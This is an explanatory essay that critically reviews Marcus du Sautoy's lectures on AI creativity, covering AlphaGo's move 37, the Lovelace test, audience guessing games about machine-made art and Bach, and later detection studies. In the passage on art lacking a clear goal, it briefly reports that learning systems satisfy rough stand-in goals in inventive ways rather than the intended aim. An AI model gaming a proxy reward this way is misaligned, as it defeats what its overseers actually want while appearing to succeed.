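# Marcus du Sautoy's public talks on whether AI can be creative

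## The book and the argument that the talks repeat

Marcus du Sautoy is a mathematician, a Fellow of the Royal Society and the Simonyi Professor for the Public Understanding of Science at the University of Oxford. In *The Creativity Code* (2019), his book on artificial intelligence and the arts, he asks whether a computer will ever compose a symphony, write a prize-winning novel or paint a masterpiece, whether anyone could tell, and how much of our emotional response to art comes from the brain reacting to pattern. He has presented the book's argument in lecture halls, at literary festivals and on concert stages. His audiences vote on which pictures, poems and passages of music a machine made, and he concludes that AI is a collaborator that can make people more creative.

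Du Sautoy's interest in creativity comes from his work as a mathematician, which he told the podcaster Joanna Penn in March 2019 consists largely of choices. Plenty of true statements about numbers are boring, and a mathematician looks for the ones that will surprise and move a colleague. A machine that could make such choices would threaten his trade, and the talks begin with that worry. The fullest record of the argument is the lecture he gave at Oxford's Mathematical Institute on 29 May 2019. He told much the same story in interviews before and after it.

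### From Go to move 37

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, people told du Sautoy that he must be next. He wasn't worried, because mathematicians could compare their work to Go instead of chess. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. Strong players often can't say why a move is right. Du Sautoy thought good mathematics worked the same way, through pattern recognition and a feel that builds up over years. He said that when programmers tried to write down how people play Go, their programs could not even beat an amateur.

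Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, though Lee had expected to win all five.

Du Sautoy's explanation is that people now write code differently. Programmers used to work "top down", which meant they had to understand the game and tell the machine what to do. Machine learning works "bottom up", with a system that adjusts itself from examples or feedback. His example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind gave its program only the pixels on the screen and the score. The program moved the paddle at random and adjusted itself to favour the kinds of movement that raised the score. After 600 games it had found a trick that du Sautoy and a friend had once been very pleased to discover. If the player knocks a tunnel through the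 left side of the wall, the ball bounces around behind it and scores with no further work. AlphaGo learned in a similar way, first from human games on the internet and then from games between versions of itself.

The history was less abrupt. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) points out that Go programs had been advancing steadily for years. One milestone, around 2006, was Crazy Stone, which chose its moves by sampling many possible continuations. Du Sautoy also overstated what AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did when he told Penn that it had to learn even the rules, and called the result "almost true creativity; something from nothing". DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules but no human games.

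Du Sautoy cared less about the result of the match than about one move in the second game. Lee had played move 36 and gone up to the hotel roof for a cigarette. While he was away, AlphaGo chose a point on the fifth line from the edge, and its human operator placed a black stone there. Players learn early on that a stone so far from the edge is weak at that stage of the game, and the commentators gasped and called it a mistake. In an interview that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, describes the broken convention more exactly. The move was a "shoulder hit", which players are taught to use only on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place.

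Du Sautoy had served on a Royal Society committee on machine learning with DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis and the philosopher Margaret Boden. He took from Boden a working definition of creativity as something new, surprising and valuable, though he isn't sure it is the best definition. He says Move 37 meets it because nobody played that way, the experts gasped, and much later in the game the stone secured the territory that decided the result.

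There is good evidence that move 37 was novel and surprising, but less that it was valuable, at least in the sense of having won the game. Cerioli and colleagues analysed the second game with KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, and found that AlphaGo's chance of winning jumped most sharply at move 50. AlphaGo played Black, which makes the odd-numbered moves, so move 50 was Lee's and the jump probably reflects a mistake by him. This doesn't mean move 37 was bad. A strong program's estimate already assumes good play, so even an excellent move may barely change it, while a mistake changes it a lot. But du Sautoy credits the win to move 37 alone, when it depended on the whole game.

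### Snowdonia and Everest

Du Sautoy next argues in the lecture that human Go players, who believed they had reached the peak of the game, were at what mathematicians call a local maximum, a point higher than everything around it but not the highest there is. He compares this to being in Snowdonia when there is an Everest elsewhere. To reach the higher peak, players would first have had to go down, through play that looks worse, and tradition discouraged them from trying. AlphaGo crossed that valley, and people now play better because of it.

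Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, fits this picture surprisingly well. Over 40 days of training, the program arrived at the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, which correspond to Snowdonia in du Sautoy's comparison. It later replaced some of them with its own sequences, which professionals now study.

The claim about human players can be checked against game records. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A move that gives the same chance as KataGo's scores 100, and one that gives a chance three percentage points lower scores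 97. The average score stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs.

They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before. These novel moves began to come earlier after 2016, and they got better. Before the change, a novel move scored about 0.61 points below a familiar one, with the player and the stage of the game held constant. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.52 points, which leaves novel moves still very slightly worse than familiar ones. If players stood on a local peak, stepping off the path should have led downhill, and it did. (An untested move will tend to be worse than a tested one almost anywhere, though, so this is only suggestive.)

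Shin and colleagues think that memorising the machine's moves can't fully explain the professionals' improvement. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves still showed the improvement when those were removed. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. They leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play. There is also a circularity in the measurement, because KataGo, which rates the moves, is itself a Go program of the new kind. It is far stronger than any person, so its ratings deserve trust, but they measure how well a move works by KataGo's own estimate.

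Newer evidence complicates the timing, because the style of top players was already changing eight years before move 37. Cerioli and colleagues studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured "tension", roughly how far the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens to the others. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Better play in general can't explain the rise, because higher-ranked players' games show less tension than those of lower-ranked players.

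Two further details in the same paper weaken the idea that a wide new territory opened up. The paper cites earlier work in which players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns. Machines also don't seem to play further from the edge in general, though a listener might draw that lesson from move 37. Professionals have played slightly further in since 2016, but the engine Leela Zero stays close to human habits, and a mixed group of tournament programs plays nearer the edge than people do. Du Sautoy is right that human Go improved after AlphaGo, following a long plateau. "A higher mountain" describes the quality scores well, but it is a worse description of the change in style, which had started earlier and may have made players more alike.

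### Lovelace's objection and the Lovelace test

Du Sautoy turns from Go to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. Lovelace thought the engine might compose elaborate music, but she warned that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Du Sautoy accepts this for top-down code, where any creativity belongs to the programmer. He thinks learning puts some distance between the code and the coder, and he offers the Lovelace test to judge whether that distance is large enough. A machine passes if it originates a creative work of art, it can repeat the process, and its programmer cannot explain how the algorithm produced the output. The requirement to repeat the process rules out works that result from a hardware glitch or added randomness.

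The test comes from Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci's *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), and the original is much harder to pass. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, set out the details in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (2001). The output can be a sentence or a mathematical proof as well as art. The designer may take months, even a year or two, to find an explanation, and may freeze the system and inspect its parts. Anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources may take the designer's place. The final version of the definition requires an explanation "by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base, and core functions", where A is the machine.

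Du Sautoy leaves out that last clause, which makes the test much harder to pass. In his version, a machine passes if its programmer is merely baffled. Bringsjord imagines the theorem-proving program OTTER settling a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and the press hailing it as brilliant. OTTER would still fail, because its designer can point to the axioms, the search method and the rules of inference. Bringsjord counts that as a perfect explanation, even though the designer could not have found the proof. By the same standard, DeepMind could explain move 37 by describing AlphaGo's networks, training and search.

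A programmer's bafflement is a poor sign of originality, because it depends on what the programmer knows. A neural network that keeps a car in its lane may be just as hard to explain as AlphaGo, and nobody thinks it original. If engineers worked out tomorrow how AlphaGo arrived at move 37, the move would be no less new. They had part of the explanation soon after the match. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes Fan Hui, a European Go champion who examined the data at DeepMind. He found that AlphaGo had predicted a different move until shortly before, and that, according to its data, a human would hardly consider move 37, a shoulder hit.

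Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the opposite criticism of the strict version, that no machine can ever pass it, because anyone able to build the machine could, given time, explain what it did. For a learning system, they could trace its output back to the data. Riedl's replacement test drops the explanation condition. A human judge names a kind of work and a list of constraints, and the machine must produce a work that satisfies them.

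Bringsjord discussed AlphaGo in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview on a site that openly champions human exceptionalism. He conceded that black-box systems meet one of his criteria, since their developers don't know how the output came about. But he rejected AlphaGo, arguing that Go is a simple, fully defined task that enough computation would solve perfectly, so a surprising solution is problem-solving and not "genuine origination". A novel of the right sort would impress him. His view is reasonable, but it relies on a condition missing from his published definition, which doesn't specify how hard or how well defined the task must be.

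The best reply on du Sautoy's behalf drops the argument from opacity and returns to Lovelace's actual claim, that credit for whatever the engine produces belongs to the person who ordered it. For move 37, that looks false in any useful sense. DeepMind's staff ordered AlphaGo to win, but none of them knew this way of doing it. Du Sautoy himself said on the podcast The 21st Century Creative that a person writing the code by hand would have told the program never to play there. That is much better evidence than anyone's failure to explain the network. A critic can answer that the rules, the goal and the training still came from people. But people don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly says that human beings can do only what their biology permits, and that it isn't obvious that a program's constraints differ in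 kind. The reply shows only that AlphaGo found something its makers did not put there. Whether that deserves the word "originate" depends on whether originality also requires choosing one's own goal, which AlphaGo did not do.

### Outside the game

AlphaGo also had a clear goal, and du Sautoy recognises that art is harder for a computer because it lacks one. In the Oxford lecture he remarks that surprise and value are quick to judge in a game. AlphaGo's move made the commentators gasp, and it won. Elsewhere both are subjective, and a creative computer would have to learn what people find surprising and valuable.

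This gap is bigger than the talks suggest. AlphaGo could show that centuries of expert opinion was wrong because the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever the experts think. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction across machine learning. Systems that learn from reward find strategies that experts missed when people can specify the goal well, but when the goal is only a rough stand-in for what people care about, the systems find equally inventive ways to satisfy the stand-in. In painting or poetry, every available score is a stand-in, such as likeness to an old master or the approval of a second program. If the score comes from existing human taste, a machine that follows it has no obvious way to show that this taste has missed something better.

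In the interview with Penn, du Sautoy partly answers this by saying that some arts resemble games, since music is fairly self-contained and poets often bind themselves with rules. That may well make these arts easier to imitate, but the rules of a sonnet only determine which lines are allowed, not which sonnet is best. At this point in the talks, du Sautoy asks the audience to vote on who made the work. People can mistake a machine's work for a person's without thinking it is good.

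## The Oxford lecture of May 2019: guessing which pictures and poems a machine made

Everyone in the Oxford audience had a card with a blue human face on one side and a red robot face on the other. When du Sautoy showed a picture or read a poem, people held up the blue side if they thought a person had made it and the red side if they thought a machine had. A camera filmed the hall, a program counted the blue and red faces, and a bar on the screen showed the split.

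The counting program was itself a small demonstration of machine learning. Du Sautoy's team trained it on about 600 random pictures to which they had added card faces, telling it how many cards of each colour were in each picture. It could then pick out the cards without mistaking a red jacket for a red "robot" card. The count was still rough because the camera missed some people near the edges, as du Sautoy acknowledged to the audience.

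### A Rembrandt and the Next Rembrandt

The first exhibit was a pair of portraits, one by Rembrandt and one from a 2016 project called the Next Rembrandt, which used software to produce a new painting in his style. Du Sautoy chose the portrait on the left by coin toss and asked the audience about it. He estimated the vote at 60 to 30 for "machine".

Most of the audience seems to have guessed correctly, but the published transcript leaves some doubt. In it, du Sautoy congratulates the audience on voting correctly, which would make the left portrait the machine's, but then calls that portrait "the Rembrandts". The transcript is full of misheard words, so he may well have said "the Next Rembrandt".

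Du Sautoy described the makers as a team in Holland who wanted to see whether AI could understand Rembrandt's style. They were the Amsterdam branch of the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson and its partners. Hyperallergic's *Too Rembrandt to Fail* reports that the agency was responding to ING Bank, which had asked for an experiment in innovation as part of its arts sponsorship. A 3D printer built up the surface in 13 layers to imitate the relief of real brushstrokes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *"New" Rembrandt Created, 347 Years After the Dutch Master's Death*. The project's spokeswoman told Hyperallergic that the result was "100% Rembrandt" because every decision was based on data about his work.

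Science Gallery Dublin's exhibition page, *The Next Rembrandt*, gives a more careful account. It calls the painting convincing but says it is unclear how much the computer generated by itself and how much designers and artisans did. So even if the audience was correct to vote "machine", people did some of the work.

The Guardian's art critic Jonathan Jones had called the project a "horrible, tasteless, insensitive and soulless travesty". Du Sautoy read this out, made fun of Jones's shirt, and then conceded that nobody needs more Rembrandts. He defended the project by arguing that algorithms detect things in art that people have missed, but admitted that he had seen no new insight into Rembrandt. His two examples, neither of which required making an imitation, were Netflix's software, which grouped films by viewers' ratings and sometimes found a genre that had no name, and an analysis of the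 fractal patterns in Jackson Pollock's drip paintings.

Gary Schwartz, an art historian who contributed to the project, offers a better defence. Kill Screen quotes him as saying that the technique lets people test their own ideas about Rembrandt's paintings "in concrete, visual form". One of du Sautoy's anecdotes supports this. A Rembrandt expert dismissed the portrait, but could fault it only for handling paint in a manner 20 years too early for the style of the picture. The fake had prompted a fairly precise observation about Rembrandt. This doesn't answer Jones, though, who objected to using technology for this purpose at all and could still call the painting a travesty even if it fooled everybody.

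### Four paintings against four

Du Sautoy next showed two groups of four paintings, one by people and one by a machine, and again asked the audience which had made the group on the left. The vote was so close that he compared it to Brexit. A majority said "machine", but the machine's paintings were on the right.

The machine-made pictures came from a creative adversarial network, a pair of competing programs that *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. One program, the generator, turns random numbers into images without access to any paintings. The other, the discriminator, has trained on about 75,000 paintings labelled with 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. For each image, the discriminator sends back one signal for how much it resembles art in general and another for how easily it fits a known style. The generator adjusts itself to raise the first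 signal and lower the second.

The style signal is a penalty to which each style adds −[(1/*K*) log *p* + (1 − 1/*K*) log(1 − *p*)], where *K* is the number of styles and *p* is the probability that the discriminator gives to that style. Each style adds least when *p* equals 1/*K*. With 25 styles, the penalty is therefore lowest when the discriminator gives an image a 4 percent chance of being Baroque, a 4 percent chance of being Cubist and so on, and it grows without limit as the discriminator becomes certain of any one style. When Elgammal and colleagues removed the penalty, the system produced blurry suggestions of portraits and landscapes, whereas the images made with it had no recognisable subject.

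Du Sautoy described the generator as the art historian, which learns every style and then avoids them all. The actual arrangement suits his argument better. He then quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who thought invention takes two, one to make up combinations and one to choose. Du Sautoy said that he and his mathematical collaborators divide their work the same way.

His account of how people reacted to the pictures is less accurate. He said the machine's paintings had been on show at the Basel art fair in 2016, where visitors who didn't know an AI was involved engaged with them more emotionally than with the human ones. In the paper, the Art Basel paintings are 25 works by human artists, which Elgammal and colleagues used for comparison. The viewers were online workers looking at images on a screen, and in the main experiment the researchers asked them whether an artist or a computer had made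 each one. They answered "artist" for 53 percent of the machine's images, 41 percent of the Art Basel works and 85 percent of a set of Abstract Expressionist paintings.

The claim about emotion has some basis. In another experiment, 21 workers rated how far they agreed that a picture was communicating with them, or that it left them inspired, on a scale from 1 to 5. The machine's images averaged 2.7 and 2.5, and the Art Basel works 2.1 and 1.9. The machine scored higher, but all four averages were below the midpoint of 3, so viewers tended to disagree that either group of pictures moved them. The researchers had left out Art Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, which would have given the human artists away. This was sensible, but it means the 41 percent figure applies only to contemporary paintings without some of their most human features.

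### Three poems and a parody

Du Sautoy read the audience three poems rather than giving them pairs to compare, and a machine could have written any number of the three.

The first poem was by the Victorian poet Gerard Manley Hopkins, and a large majority voted "machine". Du Sautoy said he had picked him because he had never understood any of his poems. The second was by Mez Breeze, an Australian poet who mixes verse with computer code. A small majority correctly voted "human", perhaps suspecting a double bluff. The third was by the Cybernetic Poet, a program by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The record of this vote is also unclear. Du Sautoy first announced that the audience had voted "machine", then accepted a correction that it had voted "human", and soon afterwards told the audience it had "sniffed out" the machine.

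Du Sautoy presented the program as machine learning that had absorbed Yeats, Keats and Eliot. That is loosely right, but he didn't mention its age. *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, a chapter of Kurzweil's 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, describes a program that reads a set of poems, models their word sequences and writes new stanzas from that model. So the program was about 29 years old at the time of the lecture, and long predated the systems that du Sautoy credits with changing what computers can do.

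Kurzweil had also run a guessing test with 28 stanzas, 16 of them from the program. Thirteen adults got 63 percent right and three children got 48 percent. One of the program's stanzas opens "Imagine now", as the poem in Oxford did. Kurzweil had chosen human stanzas that made sense on their own, and he recognised that whole poems would be a harder problem.

Better evidence was available in 2019. In a 2017 experiment by Jack Hopkins and Douwe Kiela, readers attributed 53.8 percent of a neural network's poems to people and 48.6 percent of the human poems to a machine, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry.

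Du Sautoy's last piece of writing, which he did not put to a vote, was the opening of a Harry Potter parody by the comedy group Botnik. He said Botnik had trained an algorithm on J.K. Rowling's books to write an eighth, and he used the result to show that AI could manage a good phrase but not a longer structure. People actually wrote the parody with a predictive keyboard, which offered 18 likely next words at a time for a writer to pick from. Vice's *A Bot Wrote a Very Weird Chapter of Harry Potter* reports that a team of writers produced blocks of text this way, and that the best pieces were then "artfully woven together". Nat Towsen, the Botnik writer who did the weaving, said on Twitter that it was "not automated" and that he had written some copy to fill the gaps.

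Botnik's writers deserve much of the credit for "leathery sheets of rain", the image that du Sautoy admired, and much of the blame for the nonsense, since they were comedians and wanted Ron to start eating Hermione's family. The text is therefore poor evidence of what AI could or couldn't write in 2019. Later that evening, after his experiment with Bach, du Sautoy warned that many AI projects involve a lot of human input, which is hidden because the story is better without it.

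### What the vote can measure

The audience probably got two or three of the five exhibits right: the Rembrandt, the poem by Breeze and possibly the Cybernetic Poet. Someone tossing a coin for each exhibit would get two or three right in 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or 62.5 percent of the time. Five exhibits are too few to show whether an audience has any skill. Even a perfect score would happen by luck once in 32 attempts.

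Counting people instead of exhibits looks more promising. If 200 people guessed at random, the share voting "machine" would fall between about 43 and 57 percent 95 percent of the time, so the large majority who attributed Hopkins's poem to a machine were not guessing blindly. They were wrong, apparently because they shared an idea of what a machine's poem sounds like and Hopkins's fitted it. The calculation assumes that people voted independently, but they could see one another's cards, and the bar was still moving as du Sautoy described the vote on the paintings.

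The choice of human works matters at least as much. A program from 1990 can look respectable next to a poet whom the lecturer finds incomprehensible and another who imitates computer code, but it might have looked hopeless next to a plain poem that develops an argument.

How the question is asked matters too. When Elgammal and colleagues repeated their experiment, the main change was to ask about authorship last, after five other questions about the picture. The share of the machine's images that people credited to an artist rose from 53 to 75 percent. The images were the same, so in Oxford, too, a quick show of cards and a slower look might have given quite different results.

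Du Sautoy presented the pictures in pairs and the poems one at a time. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tried both formats with images on 46 Polish students of cognitive and computer science. They picked out the machine's image 75 percent of the time when it appeared beside a human one, but were right only 46 percent of the time about images shown alone. I expect a comparison helps, but the study can't show how much, because the two tasks used different pictures and the second had only three. Nearly everyone got one pair right, Klimt's *The Kiss* and a machine's variation on it, and without that pair the 75 percent falls to about 71 percent.

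Even a larger, better-controlled vote would not test creativity. Elgammal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that copied human art perfectly would be judged human more often than an inventive one. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that such tests confuse passing as human with artistic success, and recommends them mainly for checking whether a piece conforms to a given style. Under Boden's criterion, creative work must be new and surprising, but a guessing vote can reward familiar work, because the safest way to pass as human is to resemble what people have already made.

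### Controlled studies

Du Sautoy's broader suggestion, that people often can't tell machine-made work from human work, has held up much better than the evidence he gave for it. Readers now perform at about chance level when judging whether a person or a machine wrote a short poem.

Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months coaching the language model GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry, with critiques and revisions as in a human workshop. They then gave 50 humanities students and graduates three of its poems and three by established poets. The readers judged the poets' work to be human-written 54 percent of the time and GPT-4's work to be human-written 52 percent of the time. The study is small, and each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The researchers also selected 18 of the 30 poems that the model wrote for the test, partly to avoid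 near-duplicates, so people also helped shape this work.

Studies of other kinds of verse found similar results. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems, with an average accuracy of 51 percent. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers judged English poems with 45 percent accuracy, slightly worse than guessing.

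People do a little better with pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test that a popular blog ran in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them from AI. The median score was 60 percent. They also found that taste and detection are hard to separate. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this held whether or not a human had made it. People may take their pleasure as a sign of a human maker, or they may enjoy a work more once they believe a person made it. The data can't settle which. Either way, the votes in Oxford may partly have recorded what the audience liked, and the heavy vote against a baffling poem by Hopkins would fit that. (In the much smaller experiment by Elgammal and colleagues, the link between liking an image and crediting an artist was weak.)

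Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one from the AI service Suno and one by an independent musician. Among listeners who picked one song as the machine's, 53 percent were right when the songs were paired at random, no better than chance, and 66 percent were right when the songs were similar. Comparison seems to help most when the two works are otherwise similar. That counts in favour of du Sautoy's first exhibit, where both portraits were in the style of one painter.

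Listeners who had played an instrument for over ten years did better in that study, as did those who already knew about AI music. But in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a 2026 listening experiment, people with at least three years of conservatory training performed at chance on the machine's music and misattributed most of the human music. The strongest evidence that experience helps is for prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research in which ordinary readers are right about 50 percent of the time, and only about 55 percent after training, while people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Almost nobody in the 2019 audience could have had that kind of practice.

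### Novels since 2019

In Oxford, du Sautoy thought poetry suited machines because it is short and readers supply much of its meaning. He said writing a novel was "still way beyond" AI. That was true then, and it remained a common view for years. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers in blind comparisons preferred excerpts from a model trained on an author's complete works to imitations by expert writers. It also states that no language model could balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help.

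In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) present a system that writes stories of up to 100,000 words, a normal length for a novel. They found no noticeable loss of consistency or writing quality between 10,000 and 100,000 words, though they still call full-length novels challenging.

Human readers have rated AI-written books too. The books in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) average 49,000 words, and readers scored them above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which covers several languages, AI-written books scored 4.45 for coherence but only 3.73 for engagement, or how well they hold a reader's interest. Raters in both studies read five passages from each book, so they could judge whether the story made sense from one passage to the next but could hardly judge whether the ending was satisfying.

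## Bach with machine-written passages, at the Barbican and in Oxford

Du Sautoy tested music differently from pictures and poems. The audience heard a single piece, partly by Bach and partly by a machine, and people turned their cards over whenever they thought the music had switched between the two. He did this at the Barbican, an arts centre in London, on 9 March 2019, and again in the Oxford lecture that May.

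### The Barbican

The London show marked 40 years of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about structures that mathematics, art and music share. The Royal Society had promised in its announcement, *The Eternal Golden Braid* (2019), that an algorithm would compose its own piece for the audience to spot. Instead, the harpsichordist Mahan Esfahani played a piece by Bach in which an algorithm had filled several gaps.

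Marianne Freiberger, who edits the mathematics magazine Plus, describes the evening in its article *The eternal golden braid* (2019). She credits the algorithm to Parag K. Mital, a computational artist. Esfahani played the piece twice, the second time with the answers showing, so people could see where they had gone wrong. Nobody properly analysed the votes, so the only evidence of how well people guessed is the impressions of those who were there.

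Freiberger had brought Oscar Bandtlow, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London who knows Bach's music deeply and knew this piece particularly well. Even he was sometimes unsure which passages were Bach's, although he could compare what he heard with his memory of the real notes as well as with Bach's style. Both of them felt sure that certain passages came from the machine, but they found it hard to explain why.

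Esfahani found the machine's passages harder to learn because they lacked direction and had less mirroring between the parts. He had to look at every note, which he didn't need to do with Bach.

The missing analysis is a pity, because du Sautoy had colleagues who knew how to do it. In 2017 he had co-founded PRiSM, the Centre for Practice & Research in Science & Music in Manchester, with the composer Emily Howard and the computer scientist David De Roure. The Royal Northern College of Music's case study *PRiSM* describes an app the centre helped develop, which lets concertgoers mark what they hear as they hear it. At one concert, 249 people out of 600 used it to show how they divided a piece by Ligeti into sections. At another, in Oxford, 500 people marked where they thought they heard palindromes in a Haydn symphony. A similar record for the Bach would have shown how long each listener took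 to react, which a count of raised cards can't show.

### Predicting the next note

The composer who assembled the piece was apparently Robert Laidlow, a doctoral student at PRiSM whom du Sautoy co-supervised. Laidlow's *Artificial Intelligence Within the Creative Process of Contemporary Classical Music* (2022) lists it as *Turing Test // Prelude*, premiered by Esfahani at the Barbican. Laidlow says the first version used Clara, a program by Christine Payne, a classical pianist who worked at the AI company OpenAI. This doesn't quite match Freiberger's credit to Mital, but both may be right. Laidlow thanks Mital among the collaborators who lent him expertise and algorithms, and Mital may have run or adapted Clara for the show.

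Clara treats music as text. Payne explains her notation in FloydHub's interview *Generating classical music with neural networks*. The symbol "p20" starts a piano note at pitch 20, "endp20" stops it, and "wait3" lets three time steps pass. A neural network trained on long strings of these symbols learns to estimate the probability of each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. To compose, the program picks a likely symbol, adds it to the string and repeats. Always picking the most likely symbol can make it repeat a short pattern, so it sometimes picks the second or third most likely.

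In practice, the program can't make full use of all the symbols so far. Clara is a "long short-term memory" network, which keeps a summary of what it has processed in a fixed set of numbers and revises them after every symbol. Earlier details tend to fade, and a few minutes of keyboard music can run to thousands of symbols. Bach may state an idea at the start, take it through several keys and bring it back near the end. By then, the network's summary may retain little of the opening, so the program has no basis for returning to it. The passage can therefore lack overall direction even when each note is plausible given the last few.

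Laidlow found that Clara couldn't reliably stay coherent for more than a few bars. Payne hoped for something quite modest, a network that would play a short phrase, repeat it once, then start it a third time and continue into a longer musical idea.

Esfahani complained that Clara's notes were hard to anticipate, even though Clara picked them because they were likely to follow the ones before. He probably had trouble because a good player reads ahead by sensing where a phrase is going.

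Clara also works only forwards, so it can continue the Bach before a gap but can't aim for the Bach after it. Du Sautoy told the Oxford audience that some other programs take account of where the music has to end up.

### The Oxford version

In Oxford, a pianist from the Mathematical Institute played about four minutes of music based on what du Sautoy called the fourth English Suite. That suite is in F major, but Laidlow's thesis gives the source as the prelude from a "D major suite", so either Laidlow misremembered the key or different versions used different pieces. The pianist, called "Kobe" in the transcript, was probably Kobi Kremnitzer, a professor at the institute who is listed with du Sautoy on the programme for a later event, the University of Oxford's *Building a bright future for Mathematical Consciousness Science* (2021).

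Du Sautoy asked everyone to begin with the blue "human" side of the card showing. But the machine had written the opening, and he said the audience took quite a long time to notice. He admitted that starting everyone on blue had "slightly biased things".

The bias may have been large. Undecided people tend to leave their cards alone, so most doubtful listeners would have counted as votes for Bach. The audience also had nothing to compare the opening with, since they had not yet heard any of the real suite. Du Sautoy could have started half the hall on red. The difference between the two halves' votes, and how long it lasted, would have shown how much the starting side mattered.

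For the rest of the piece, du Sautoy gave impressions but no numbers. The audience seemed confident during Bach and edgy during the machine's passages, with surges of red at some giveaway moments. At a few "horrific moments", people took Bach for the machine. He called the result "pretty convincing", though his description suggests the audience could hear a difference at least some of the time.

Even a full count would need a careful baseline. Someone who never turned the blue card over would be right whenever the music was Bach's, so if Bach wrote 60 percent of the piece, that person would score 60 percent. Laidlow made the gaps different lengths to stop people from scoring 50 percent this way, but unequal gaps only change the score they would get. His better precaution was to start some gaps in the middle of a phrase, to catch out listeners who know classical music and turn their cards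 at each cadence, where a phrase comes to rest.

### The ban on human improvements

Du Sautoy insisted that the machine's passages be entirely its own, so Laidlow could not improve them, even at the end, where the program filled in the last chord but left out the note that would have resolved it. The rule was a sensible response to projects that hide how much people contributed, as some coverage of the Harry Potter parody did.

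The rule covered the notes, but Laidlow could still choose between passages. For a later version, which used Payne's next program, MuseNet, he had to generate a great deal of material before he found a passage that led convincingly back into the Bach. He could have written a short link himself, but he thought that would go against the spirit of the experiment. He picked whatever sounded most like Bach to him, and he describes his role as a curator's. He probably did much the same with Clara, which also has a problem with endings.

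Choosing which passages to play can greatly affect the audience's vote. Suppose only one passage in 50 would pass for Bach. A composer who listens to 200 can expect to find four, and the audience never hears the other 196. The vote then measures Laidlow's judgment as well as the program's ability.

The pianist had told du Sautoy beforehand that he could feel the AI very clearly, because its passages had awkward fingerings while Bach's writing fitted under the hand. Laidlow says performers often make this comment, and he traces it to the data. A program can learn from notation that a stave of piano music rarely has more than four notes at once, but notation contains no direct information about fingers. The awkward fingering is a real difference from Bach, who was a keyboard player himself, but it doesn't show that the machine's music was worse to listen to. Performers may also have known in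 advance which passages were which.

### Two chorales

Du Sautoy was due to speak on the subject on 1 December 2019, in the Orchestra of the Age of Enlightenment's series of Sunday concerts with talks. The Camden New Journal announced the series for London and Oxford in *Bach, the Universe and Everything* (2019). The following March, the orchestra released the talk as *Bach, the Universe and Everything Podcast with Marcus du Sautoy* (2020), along with its performance of the cantata *Nun komm, der Heiden Heiland*. Du Sautoy presented two chorales, one by Bach and one by a computer, according to the orchestra's summary of the episode, *Bach, the Universe and Everything*.

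A chorale is a hymn tune, which Bach typically harmonised for four voices. Du Sautoy had explained in the Oxford lecture that chorales suit machines because they don't change key very often, and because filling in the harmony under a given tune is a bit like filling in a Sudoku. The tune also supplies the overall shape, which Clara handled badly.

The Futures Centre summarises a test of DeepBach, a program that imitates Bach's chorales, in which more than 1,600 people heard different harmonies of the same melody. Over 400 of them were professional musicians or music students. Around half of the listeners took DeepBach's harmonies for Bach's, and 75 percent recognised the real Bach. If they heard equal numbers of each, they were right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the program often fooled people but they could still hear some difference.

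### AI as a collaborator

Du Sautoy ended the Oxford lecture by saying that AI in the arts is about collaboration and not competition. He argued that people often behave like machines and repeat the same ideas, as he does himself in mathematics. An AI, he said, could push people out of these habits and make them more creative again.

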